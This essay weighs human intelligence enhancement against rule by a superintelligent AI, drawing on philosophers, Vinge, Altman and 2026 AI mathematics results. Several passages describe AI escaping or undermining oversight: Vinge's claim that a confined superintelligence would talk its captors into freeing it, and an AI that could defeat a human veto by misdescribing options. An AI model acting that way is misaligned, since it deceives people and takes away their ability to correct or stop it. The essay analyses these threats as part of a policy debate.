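# Raising Human Intelligence as an Alternative to Rule by AI

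## Rule by AI and the proposal to raise humans instead

Several companies are trying to build machines that outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work. If they succeed, the decisions that shape a society may pass to systems whose reasoning its members cannot follow. Much of the research on AI safety is about how to give such machines the right goals. Another proposal is to teach people, connect them to computers or alter their brains until they understand what the machines have learned and can keep making decisions for themselves. Versions of this idea date from around 1960, and some leaders of AI and brain-implant companies have since adopted it.

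### The terms of the question

A *superintelligence* is a system that far outperforms the best humans at almost all intellectual work. In an early definition from 1997, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in the wiki entry *Superintelligence* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research). He counted general wisdom and social skills among the fields, so a chess program that no grandmaster can beat falls well short. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) adopts Bostrom's 2014 definition, which doesn't specify what a superintelligence is made of. An altered human could in principle qualify, though in debates about AI the word nearly always means a machine.

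No such machine existed in late 2026, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the company's newest models with solving two open problems in black-hole physics and with converting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check in 30 hours of work. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish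 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

An AI is *aligned* if it has the goals its makers or humanity would want it to have. Under *AI-led rule*, AI systems make the decisions that shape society, and humans cannot effectively review or reverse them. Misaligned superintelligence is the more familiar worry, but AI-led rule could come about even with a perfectly aligned system. Parliaments could remain in place while ministers sign what the system drafts, unable to tell a good draft from a bad one. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined something close to this as part of a happy outcome. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) says the best that unaltered people could hope for was benign treatment, and perhaps "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

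*Dependence* means relying on an AI for results one can neither produce nor check without it. Most use of machines doesn't involve dependence, since a person who multiplies with a calculator could also do the calculation on paper. Erler and Müller point out that a calculator gives the right product without improving the user's mathematics, because it takes over the reasoning. They therefore distinguish enhancements, which change how a person functions, from the wider class of intellectual augmentation, which includes anything that improves a person's decisions or mental performance.

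*Uplift*, a more demanding idea than augmentation, means raising human intelligence or understanding a long way towards that of a superintelligence, by any method. A country could have a great deal of augmentation without any uplift. If every citizen consulted a superb AI adviser, the country might make far better decisions than any country does today, yet its citizens might understand no more than they do now.

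### Checking, following and commanding

Understanding comes in degrees, and a plan that promises one degree may deliver another. An operation to remove a diseased gallbladder shows three of them. The patient can check at least part of the result without knowing any anatomy, because the attacks of pain stop and a second doctor finds nothing wrong on a scan. A medical student who watches the operation can follow it. She can explain why the surgeon identifies the ducts before cutting any of them and what would happen if he cut the wrong one, but no hospital would let her operate. The surgeon commands the procedure and can perform it again on a patient whose ducts run in unusual places.

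*Checking* is confirming that a result is right, *following* is understanding why it is right, and *commanding* is being able to produce such results oneself. The patient's check is weak because it comes after the surgery, covers only what the patient can feel or another doctor can report, and depends on trusting that other doctor. Without the scan and the second doctor, the patient could check very little.

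To escape AI-led rule, people need at least to be able to check decisions in time to reverse them. For some decisions, checking may be enough. Engineers can test a bridge design by loading a model of it until it breaks, whoever designed it. But nobody can test a new constitution for fifty years before adopting it, so people would presumably have to understand the reasons for it as well. Erler and Müller make a similar recommendation, that AI advisers always give users a detailed justification for their advice, but admit this may be hard to achieve given how AI systems work. Having command of everything a superintelligence could do would be much harder, because a human would have to be a superintelligence to manage it.

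### Three routes to uplift

The mildest way to raise human intelligence is to have an AI teach people, without altering their brains. The AI explains its results, finds the gaps in what the learner knows and fills them in a workable order. Not every helpful AI teaches, as two designs for a moral adviser described by Erler and Müller show. One takes the values a person professes, works out what they imply and recommends an action. The other behaves like Socrates and prods the user to think more carefully. The same model could probably power either adviser, but only the Socratic one has much chance of leaving its user more capable when it is switched off.

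A *brain interface* is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Electrodes implanted inside the skull give sharper readings than a headset that measures activity through the scalp, but implanting them risks bleeding, infection and brain damage. Paralysed people have used such devices to control tablets, wheelchairs and robotic limbs by thought. Devices that also stimulate the brain were still in research and development when Erler and Müller wrote. Supporters of uplift hope that a good enough connection would let a person draw on an AI as directly as on memory. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, has spoken of reaching superhuman intelligence this way, and Merge Labs, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, is also working on interfaces. Erler and Müller find the ambition much clearer than the details of how to achieve it.

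*Enhancement*, in the narrower sense that matters for uplift, means changing the brain itself through genes, drugs, stimulation, added tissue or emulation. In emulation, the most radical of these, researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. The simulated person might have many of the advantages that the Alignment Forum entry lists for an AI, such as running on better hardware, living indefinitely and sharing knowledge among copies.

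The routes can overlap. Vinge thought that implanting a grid of receivers in a fully developed brain would achieve little, and proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electronics from the start. This would be both an interface and an enhancement. A human and an AI can also work together on the same decisions without surgery. Such a *joined system* may perform very well while the human in it understands little, so its performance alone is poor evidence of uplift.

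### Before superintelligence or after it

People who talk about making humans smarter in response to AI may mean either of two plans. In one, humans raise their own intelligence before superintelligence exists, and the smarter humans then build it safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want AI development halted, have proposed such a plan. It doesn't require anyone to trust a superintelligence at the outset, but it does require time. Either enhancement has to outpace AI research, or governments have to hold that research back, possibly for as long as it takes children with altered genes to grow up.

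On the other plan, the superintelligence comes first and then raises human intelligence. Time is less of a constraint here, because the machine might solve in months problems that neuroscientists have failed to solve for decades. But its goals must already be good enough that it wants humans to understand more and does not bend their minds to its own purposes. So this plan cannot replace alignment. It is a remedy for rule by AI that assumes alignment has largely succeeded, whereas the earlier plan is a way to get alignment right.

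This difference affects what counts as evidence for each plan. An AI that was brilliant at designing gene therapies would help the later plan a good deal, but it might do nothing for the earlier one, since by then a machine of that ability would already be at work. The mathematician I. J. Good stated the condition for the later plan in the 1960s. He wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" is the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge, who quotes the passage, thought Good had left out the disturbing part, which is that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

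### From symbiosis to the merge

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped to couple brains and computers so tightly that the pair would think as no human brain ever had. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. In 1957 he had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: hunting for information, plotting graphs and converting other people's data into comparable units. He thought machines could take over all of that work, while humans set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. But he said humans would set the goals "at least in the early years", which left open the possibility that machines would do so later.

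Licklider presented symbiosis as a temporary alternative to machine dominance. He conceded that machines alone would probably come to do most thinking "in the distant future", but he was interested in the period before that. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much military thinking unaided until 1980. He calculated that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He also noticed a way the partnership could go wrong. In some large automated systems, which he refused to call symbiotic, the remaining operators did only the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped".

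Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, made comprehension central to *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). Augmenting the intellect meant, among other things, giving people a useful grasp of situations that had been too complex for them. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained human working with artifacts, language and methods, in which the computer was only one artifact. People learn by small steps, each resting on earlier ones, and good tools and methods break a large problem into steps of that size. Engelbart even claimed that a person's effectiveness was unlikely to be "intelligence limited". If he was right, teaching and better tools could take humans a very long way without altering the brain. He said he had come to realise this while building his framework, but he had no experiment to support it.

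His strategy was to pursue the quickest gains first, beginning with computer programmers, and use each gain to achieve the next. Something like this loop was running at Anthropic in 2026. The Indian Express, citing METR's findings, reported that staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are often poor judges of their own output. Even if it is far too high, the loop is producing better AI models, but a productivity estimate can't show whether it is also producing researchers who understand more.

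Vinge compared the human and machine routes to greater-than-human intelligence. In a 1993 talk, written for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, he predicted that such intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, an event he called the Singularity. He used the name Intelligence Amplification for the human route, through networks, interfaces and human-computer teams. He thought it was very likely the easier route because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, whereas the builders of an AI would first have to work out what humans are and then build all of that into machines. This argument has held up badly, because neural networks learned much of what humans can do from data, without their builders first explaining how human minds do it.

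Vinge's reasons for wanting to raise human intelligence instead have lasted better. He did not believe that anyone could confine a superintelligence. If it thought a million times faster than its captors, he argued, it would eventually find helpful-sounding advice that led them to free it. He also considered a superintelligence that served people willingly. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described the result as "a new universe we never really understood, but filled with benevolent gods", and remarked that one of his own wishes might be to become one of them.

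He had also hoped to show that amplifying humans was safer, but reported that he could not. In the revised version, he wrote that amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly. A mind built from nothing might be kinder. Even if amplification succeeded, he doubted that a mind that kept growing would still have much fellow-feeling for the person it began as.

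Altman gave the idea its best-known slogan in *The Merge* in 2017, when he was already working on OpenAI. He argues that nobody can stop scientific progress for good, so superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will all arrive unless humans destroy themselves first. He also argues that two species will fight over something they both want and only one can have, in this case being the dominant species "on the planet and beyond". A merge would put humans and machines on one team whose members care about each other's well-being, which he thinks is probably the best case. Otherwise, humans may serve as the "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one) for digital intelligence and then fade away.

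If the AI's makers have not given it a desire for dominance, there is no war for merging to prevent, and the case for merging has to rest on something else. If the AI does want dominance and is strong enough to take it, Altman gives no reason why it would accept partners. Belonging to one species does not keep the peace either, since humans have fought each other for supremacy throughout their history. Vinge's fear of an elite came from that history.

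Altman also defines the merge loosely. He writes that it could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", which are very different proposals. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has since argued for merging on the narrower ground that it could let humans keep a real say in what happens. Altman believes the merge began years ago. His evidence is that phones tell people what to do, feeds determine how they feel, and he himself has great trouble resisting algorithms that no single person understands any longer. These may well be examples of merging, but they don't support Buterin's argument, because the people in them have gained neither understanding nor control.

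## Reasons to prefer more capable humans to a benevolent AI ruler

Suppose engineers solve the alignment problem and an AI takes over government. It keeps the peace, runs the hospitals well and mostly leaves people alone. Nobody can follow its reasoning or remove it from power, but few people want to, because they live better than under human governments. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, has said that humans want to be "the family pet" and be taken care of all the time. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes the remark and argues that such a future might not be so bad.

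If Luck is right, escaping rule by AI is a poor reason to raise human intelligence. The four main opposing arguments concern correcting the ruler's mistakes, living under a master, the right to rule, and human growth.

### Mistakes that nobody can see

The argument from correction starts from the thought that even a kind ruler is fallible:

1. Any ruler will sometimes be wrong, about the facts or about what people need.
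2. People can put a mistake right only if they can recognise it and have the means to reverse it.
3. Under AI-led rule, people often can't recognise the ruler's mistakes, and can't reverse them when they do.
4. So people will be unable to put some of the ruler's mistakes right, possibly for good.

An AI ruler would judge its results by its own goals, so if those were slightly wrong, a harmful policy might look like a success. It could presumably still notice and correct more obvious errors, such as designing a bridge that fell down. The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold imagine an AI that allocates resources in a health system, perhaps more fairly and efficiently than humans can. Someone has to specify its goals correctly, and senior doctors lose some discretion. Suppose the designers told it to maximise years of healthy life and forgot that many people would give up a few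 weeks to die at home. The figures would improve every year, but the doctors best placed to see the problem would no longer be making the decisions.

Putting a human nominally in charge of an AI may not help much. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher borrows a distinction from debates about military drones between systems that act only on a human command, systems that act alone while a human watches and can override them, and systems that act with no oversight. He warns that if a system relies on factors too complex for humans to understand, even people who can override it may be "ill-equipped to second-guess the algorithmic judgment". For example, an official who can cancel any court summons issued by a tax algorithm, but doesn't know why it chose those taxpayers, has no good basis for deciding which to cancel.

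This argument gets weaker as the ruler makes fewer mistakes, and it wouldn't apply to a ruler that made none. But people who can't check a ruler's decisions can't tell one that makes no mistakes from one whose mistakes are well hidden. Other AI systems could do some of the checking, but people would then be relying on agreement among several machines.

### A kind master

Even an AI ruler that made no mistakes would still have power over the people it ruled. The political philosopher Philip Pettit has revived a Roman idea of freedom on which a slave with a gentle master is as much a slave as any other. In *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026), he says that an agent dominates a person in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do any of these. He imagines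 a worker who can speak out about the government at election time only because their employer, who could fire them for it, decides to allow it.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, makes the same point with the example of a doorkeeper. Every door in front of a person is open, but the doorkeeper can shut any of them when he likes, so he is ultimately in charge even if the person is content. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Pettit notes that if getting what one wants were enough for freedom, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. People ruled by a kind AI would presumably be very content, but that would not be evidence that they were free.

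The philosopher Robert Sparrow uses this idea to argue against superintelligence. As Luck reconstructs his argument, people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. Even a friendly superintelligence would dominate them, because it could interfere in their choices and they could not control whether it did. They should therefore not want it to exist. Sparrow allows that an AI that *could not* act against human interests would leave people free, but he doubts that anyone could build one and wonders whether something with such fixed desires would count as an agent. Luck answers the second doubt well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them any less agents.

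It's less clear that a machine can wrong people in the way a master does. Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit is answering, thinks the more serious complaint is subordination, or ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. He thinks only natural persons can stand in that relation, so an AI ruler might be less objectionable than a human with the same powers. But he accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, even if it isn't subordination. Pettit's definition of domination covers collective agents as well as individuals, so it is easier to extend to machines.

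### Expertise and the right to rule

A third objection is that knowing the right answers does not entitle anyone to rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) sets out an old case for rule by experts, or epistocracy: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers, or that an elite has them. The philosopher David Estlund finds neither denial conclusive. He instead rejects the step from knowing to ruling, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. He asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in a debate with Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006) about giving economists more power.

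Estlund argues that some further principle has to connect expertise with authority, and that reasonable citizens may not accept the one proposed. He doesn't think all bosses are illegitimate. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he agrees with Caplan that majorities boss people too, and says that his question can sometimes have a satisfactory answer. A superintelligence would know far more economics than any economist, but that would not settle whether it should have authority. A reasonable person could accept that it knows more about physics and finance and still doubt that it is the best judge of when to permit an abortion.

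Danaher models his own argument on Estlund's. He uses *algocracy* for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how humans take part. He isn't thinking of machines that seize power, but of tools such as those that pick out likely tax evaders. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow humans to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both participation and comprehension.
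3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Books may sit next to kitchen appliances, and workers can't find the items in an order unless the algorithm plots the route. The workers understand that the system is meant to be efficient, but not how it works. Danaher thinks this is too little understanding when a system exercises coercive power over citizens. Citizens don't need every technical detail, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind a decision. This amounts to following, which is more than the argument from correction requires.

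*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies similar tests to a superintelligent governor. John Rawls held that political power must be justifiable by reasons accessible to all citizens, and a ruler with opaque reasoning can't offer such reasons. The paper concludes that this ruler would also fail Jürgen Habermas's requirement that people be able to contribute to decisions that affect them. A superintelligence might do better on both tests if it could explain itself in terms that people really understood. Danaher mentions work on more interpretable algorithms but says it seems to involve trade-offs.

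### Humans who never become Minds

The novelist Iain Banks wrote about a civilisation called the Culture, in which humans live for about four hundred years in perfect health, with almost everything they could want. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run the large ships and population centres. In *Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, already a prominent writer on superintelligence, treats the Culture as the standard that other fictional utopias should try to surpass and says its main problem is the Minds.

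Yudkowsky's argument from growth has roughly two premises. One is that a good life involves becoming stronger by one's own efforts and doing things with lasting consequences. The other is that people can't do much of either in a society where a Mind will do anything on request, and do it better. The Culture's citizens play very complicated games, but little depends on who wins. They also try to help less advanced civilisations, but a Mind could do that faster. He compares them to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who fight a war that the lion Aslan wins for them. He concludes that people in the Culture, however comfortable, are missing something important and "ought to grow into Minds themselves, over time".

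He wants existing people to grow beyond the human level at a pace that suits a flourishing life, without new superintelligences alongside them, and then to decide what to do with the galaxy. For similar reasons, he did not want to create a sentient superintelligence on his own authority.

Some comments under the essay raise good objections. One reader pointed out that people value some things only as means, so they want to be responsible for what matters most to them but call a plumber when the tap breaks. Another cited a later Banks novel in which a composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. The Mind says it could, but compares this to flying a helicopter to the top of a mountain that others climb. People also still play chess, although computers beat them. These examples show that humans could go on improving at things they enjoy for their own sake. They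 are less reassuring about politics, because a parliament that debates while a Mind makes the decisions does not govern.

A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin complained that Yudkowsky was only listing his own wishes. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know what an argument about things people value for their own sake could consist of, beyond sharing the images that prompt the preference. This is a weakness in the argument from growth, because not everyone shares his reaction. One reader, who admitted to not having read the books, wrote, "Please send me to the Culture".

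### The case for AI guardianship

People already depend on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. They take pills without knowing how the drugs work, and Danaher concedes that no one can understand all the reasons for the decisions that affect them. He calls this a compromise that people should probably overcome if they can. But it seems tolerable, partly because other humans can check the experts. A patient can ask for a second opinion, and a bad doctor's colleagues can report him. Under AI-led rule, there might be no human able to give a second opinion on the AI's decisions.

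Comparing an AI ruler with actual human governments helps the case for guardianship. Price and Vold want powerful machines to be better than humans ethically as well as intellectually, because humans do terrible things to one another and easily ignore the suffering of strangers. Such machines would take away some freedoms, as the laws against slavery and child labour did. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that the Culture's humans do need the Minds, to protect them from people who would overthrow a good society for glory or private gain. Another suggested that the essay was really a case for raising human wisdom before building AI, and a third replied that people had been trying to produce reliably friendly humans for at least 4,000 years, whereas a friendly AI, once it worked, could be copied.

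Price and Vold worry that machines might restrict people so skilfully that nobody would notice, and ask whether anyone wants to live in a "well-curated moral zoo". Danaher's later *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* argues that government by algorithm can both free and enslave people.

Defenders of expert rule have also attacked Estlund's standard of justification. Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections would rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. Jason Brennan, whose work Caplan discusses in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, holds that rule by the well-informed is at least less unjust than universal suffrage. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that we need not choose between democracy and expert rule, because a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a form of expert rule that escapes Estlund's objections. Their argument is hard to extend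 to a superintelligence that nobody can remove, because it concerns representatives whom voters can dismiss. But Mulligan has a point, since no tax code would be legitimate if every citizen had to follow the reasons for every law.

Luck defends the guardian even if it does dominate people. He notes that Sparrow's premises would also count against the existence of a perfectly good God, who could interfere in human choices without permission. Anyone who would like such a God to exist must reject a premise, and Luck suggests rejecting the claim that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI that could never act against human interests would have to allow the attacks, while one that could would stop them. Most readers will prefer the second AI. Luck concludes that people should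 want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while something good enough can still intervene when it is right to.

Luck supports this with the example of parents, who have to dominate their children to some extent to care for them. But good parents also prepare their children to manage without them, and a parent who kept a healthy child dependent at forty would have failed at something important. The comparison therefore seems to support a guardian that raises its wards to independence. Luck acknowledges that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone.

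A more modest form of guardianship would give people a veto. A patient who knows no medicine can still refuse an operation, and that right protects her better than a lecture on anatomy would. Similarly, people who understood little of an AI's reasoning but could shut it down would have more control over it than people who understood it well but could not. A veto may be the best answer to the argument from domination that doesn't involve uplift. However, people can use a veto sensibly only if they know what they are refusing, and an AI could keep them from ever using it by describing the options misleadingly, which would already be interference on Pettit's definition. A veto is also hard to combine with Luck's defence, because his decadent humans would have used theirs to attack the aliens.

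### Danaher on enhancement as a remedy

In 2013 Danaher proposed using drugs, brain stimulation or implants to improve people's ability to acquire knowledge, including moral knowledge. He argued that if these were available to everyone, they could help stop an elite from monopolising public decisions. Three years later, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, he asked whether the same proposal could deal with algorithms and decided that it couldn't do so alone.

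His reason depends on the size of the improvement. *Modest* enhancement brings people up to the current limits of human ability or slightly past them, while *radical* enhancement takes them far beyond. Modest enhancement might make citizens as capable as human experts, but even the cleverest person alive couldn't follow a system that sorts billions of pieces of data by methods no human can interpret.

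He sees more promise in combining enhancement with a legal right to human review. A European directive in force when he wrote gave people some protection against decisions based solely on automated processing. But some systems are too opaque for anyone to review, so the law could allow only those that the ablest humans can understand. Ordinary citizens would still have to rely on experts to tell them what a system is doing, and enhancement could solve that problem by raising everyone to the level of the ablest.

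Danaher thinks this combination is probably the most viable solution, but is pessimistic about it. Companies and governments that profit from opaque systems would resist the legal limits. The enhancements might not arrive in time, or might go only to the rich. Even enhanced people would need to learn how the systems work. The plan also gives up some of the benefits of automation, because it works partly by limiting machines to what people can understand. With a superintelligence, that loss would be enormous, because the law would have to forbid most of what made it useful.

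Radical enhancement would avoid the sacrifice, but Danaher finds it highly speculative. He isn't sure there would still be individual moral agents whose participation needed protecting if people had to link their minds to one another and to the systems that govern them.

### How much uplift would put right

Uplift is most useful for answering the argument from correction. People only need to be able to check the AI's decisions, and not everyone has to do it. A few thousand people who could audit an AI might warn everyone else about bad decisions. People would still need a way to get those decisions reversed.

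The argument from justification requires more, since a government owes reasons to everyone it coerces. Uplift for all citizens could meet this demand if it enabled them to follow the reasons for public decisions. Uplift for only a few could not, because everyone else would have to take their word for what the AI was doing and could ask them Estlund's question too. Danaher likewise objects that relying on human experts to interpret algorithms replaces algocracy with epistocracy.

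Yudkowsky proposes uplift as the answer to the argument from growth, but it matters how uplift happens and how fast. If an AI gave someone a finished intelligence overnight, she would have done nothing to earn it. A commenter called Zubon pointed out that, among six billion people, someone would want to become a Mind immediately, and would then overshadow the rest just as a machine would. Yudkowsky suggested that a single controlling power could separate people who grew too fast from the rest, or slow their experience of time so that everyone's abilities kept pace. But a power that can set the speed of everyone's thoughts is also a ruler, and a more intrusive one than most.

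Greater understanding would not by itself free people from domination, just as a prisoner who learns how every lock works is still a prisoner if the guards have the keys. Pettit holds that people must be able to take an option to be free to take it, so raising human intelligence could give them many new choices in which they might be free. But an AI ruler could still block every one of them. People would escape domination only if they gained enough power to stop the AI, and a reliable off switch might give them that power without anyone becoming more intelligent.

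If only some people were enhanced, they would be the new masters, which is close to Vinge's fear of a sinister elite. Who is enhanced first is therefore a political question as well as a medical one. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He thinks people can pass it without being equally powerful, and he allows that law, social norms and the threat of ostracism can restrain the rich. But these restraints work among people who can usually tell when someone is cheating them. An ordinary person dealing with someone whose plans she could not follow would have good reason to be afraid.

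## Whether humans can understand what a superintelligence knows

Raising human intelligence can free people from dependence on a superintelligence only if they can understand what it has learned. No amount of teaching would make a dog understand a mortgage, and humans may be equally unable to understand some of what a superintelligence knows. Or they may be able to understand all of it, but too slowly to benefit much.

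### The universal explainer and its critics

The physicist David Deutsch doesn't think humans have any such blind spots. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls them universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind could. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation:

1. A universal computer can carry out every computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
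2. The human brain is a universal computer, and understanding is a kind of computation.
3. So another mind could surpass humans only in speed and memory.
4. Humans can make up for a shortage of either with technology.

On this view, humans have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and there is no higher threshold for a superintelligence to cross. Deutsch adds that believing humans can never explain some parts of nature is much like believing in the supernatural.

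Bostrom disagrees with Deutsch. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he distinguishes minds that are merely faster than human ones from what he calls quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster presumably still couldn't do algebra. Humans may also lack mental abilities without noticing, because no one has ever had them. But Bostrom thinks a merely faster mind could eventually build one of higher quality. So he and Deutsch may disagree more about what humans could understand with their present brains than about what they could eventually reach.

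The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that humans can't understand whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can't lead to a grasp of it, and he thinks humans are closed to this property much as monkeys are closed to a good deal of what humans know. McGinn insists that the property is natural and that a different kind of mind might understand it. If he is right, the limits to human understanding are facts about humans, and believing in them doesn't require believing in anything supernatural.

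Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. A person with enough paper and time could carry out every step of a superintelligence's program by hand, but might have no idea what the answers meant. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 when he imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook and doesn't understand a word. Deutsch could reply that understanding is a program and that brains can run it. However, nobody knows how much of an idea has to be in a person's head at once for her to understand it. If most of it is in her notebooks, she may be able to look up each part without understanding the whole.

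The critics haven't proved their case either. None of them can give an example of an idea that humans can't grasp, since anyone who could explain the example would have grasped it. McGinn's problem is very hard, but people have studied it scientifically for only a short time.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more narrowly that some decisions of an advanced AI have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible to people. A complete list of the billions of numbers inside a neural network would explain its decision with perfect accuracy, but no human could understand it. A one-page summary would be readable but would leave things out.

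Requiring a fully accurate explanation sets a very high standard for understanding. Nobody has one for why a particular kettle boiled when it did, yet people understand kettles. The lack of a full explanation matters more when a summary leaves out the details that decide the case. Suppose an AI advises against building a dam because of ten thousand small correlations, none of them important alone. An engineer who reads that the site is "geologically unfavourable" still can't tell whether the advice is sound.

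### A proof too long to read

Even if Deutsch is right that humans lack only time and memory, those limits may still keep them from understanding a superintelligence. Suppose it produces a proof ten million lines long, and a mathematician reads one line every ten seconds. If she reads for eight hours every day, she needs nine and a half years to finish. She also has to remember line 4,000 when it becomes relevant at line nine million. If the machine produces one such proof a week, it will have produced nearly 500 by the time she finishes the first.

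Ten thousand mathematicians could check the same proof in an afternoon by reading a thousand lines each. If every line was correct, they would together have verified the theorem. But none of them would know why it was true, because each would have seen only a ten-thousandth of the argument.

Deutsch's best answer is that nobody understands a long argument line by line. The right concept can make such an argument much shorter. In 1987 the logician George Boolos gave an example of a simple inference whose proof would take more symbols than anyone could write down in the standard system of logic, but only about a page in a stronger system that also allows statements about properties in general. If a superintelligence has found concepts with the same effect, people might be able to follow its results by learning the concepts first. Teaching would then be much more useful than publishing the proofs.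 However, some important truths may have no short explanation, and a superintelligence would have less need than humans do to look for one.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they make up 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. A fixed procedure produced most of the results, each using on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family counts as one result, the whole collection took the equivalent of around 1,100 hours, or less than seven weeks of continuous running.

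Several of the claims are about famous problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. Another paper claims to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

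Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A mathematician who trusts Lean doesn't have to read the proof, but she still has to read the formal statement of the theorem, with its definitions, to make sure it means what it seems to mean. For example, Lean's standard library treats any number divided by zero as zero, so a statement that doesn't exclude zero could be true for a reason unrelated to the original problem. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out that people still have to judge the assumptions and significance of a formally verified result.

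A computer can check a proof that people don't follow, and it can do so quickly. Mint reports that OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. People understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem decades before Anthropic's model put it into a form a computer could check. But for many of OpenAI's results, the computer has already checked a proof that few people, if any, have understood.

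Even the checking is incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that 300 of the results have formal versions. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, that the company published about half of the results without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others and said it had found the problems in its own audit.

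Some AI results have both impressed and angered mathematicians. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had produced the Riemann result would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. But more than two dozen winners of that medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already published an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics has called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

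Some people who tried to read the papers couldn't follow them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of its author who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. When the author asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". ChatGPT may have misjudged the proof, so its answer is weak evidence about whether the proof is correct, but it illustrates the difficulty of having to rely on one AI to judge another.

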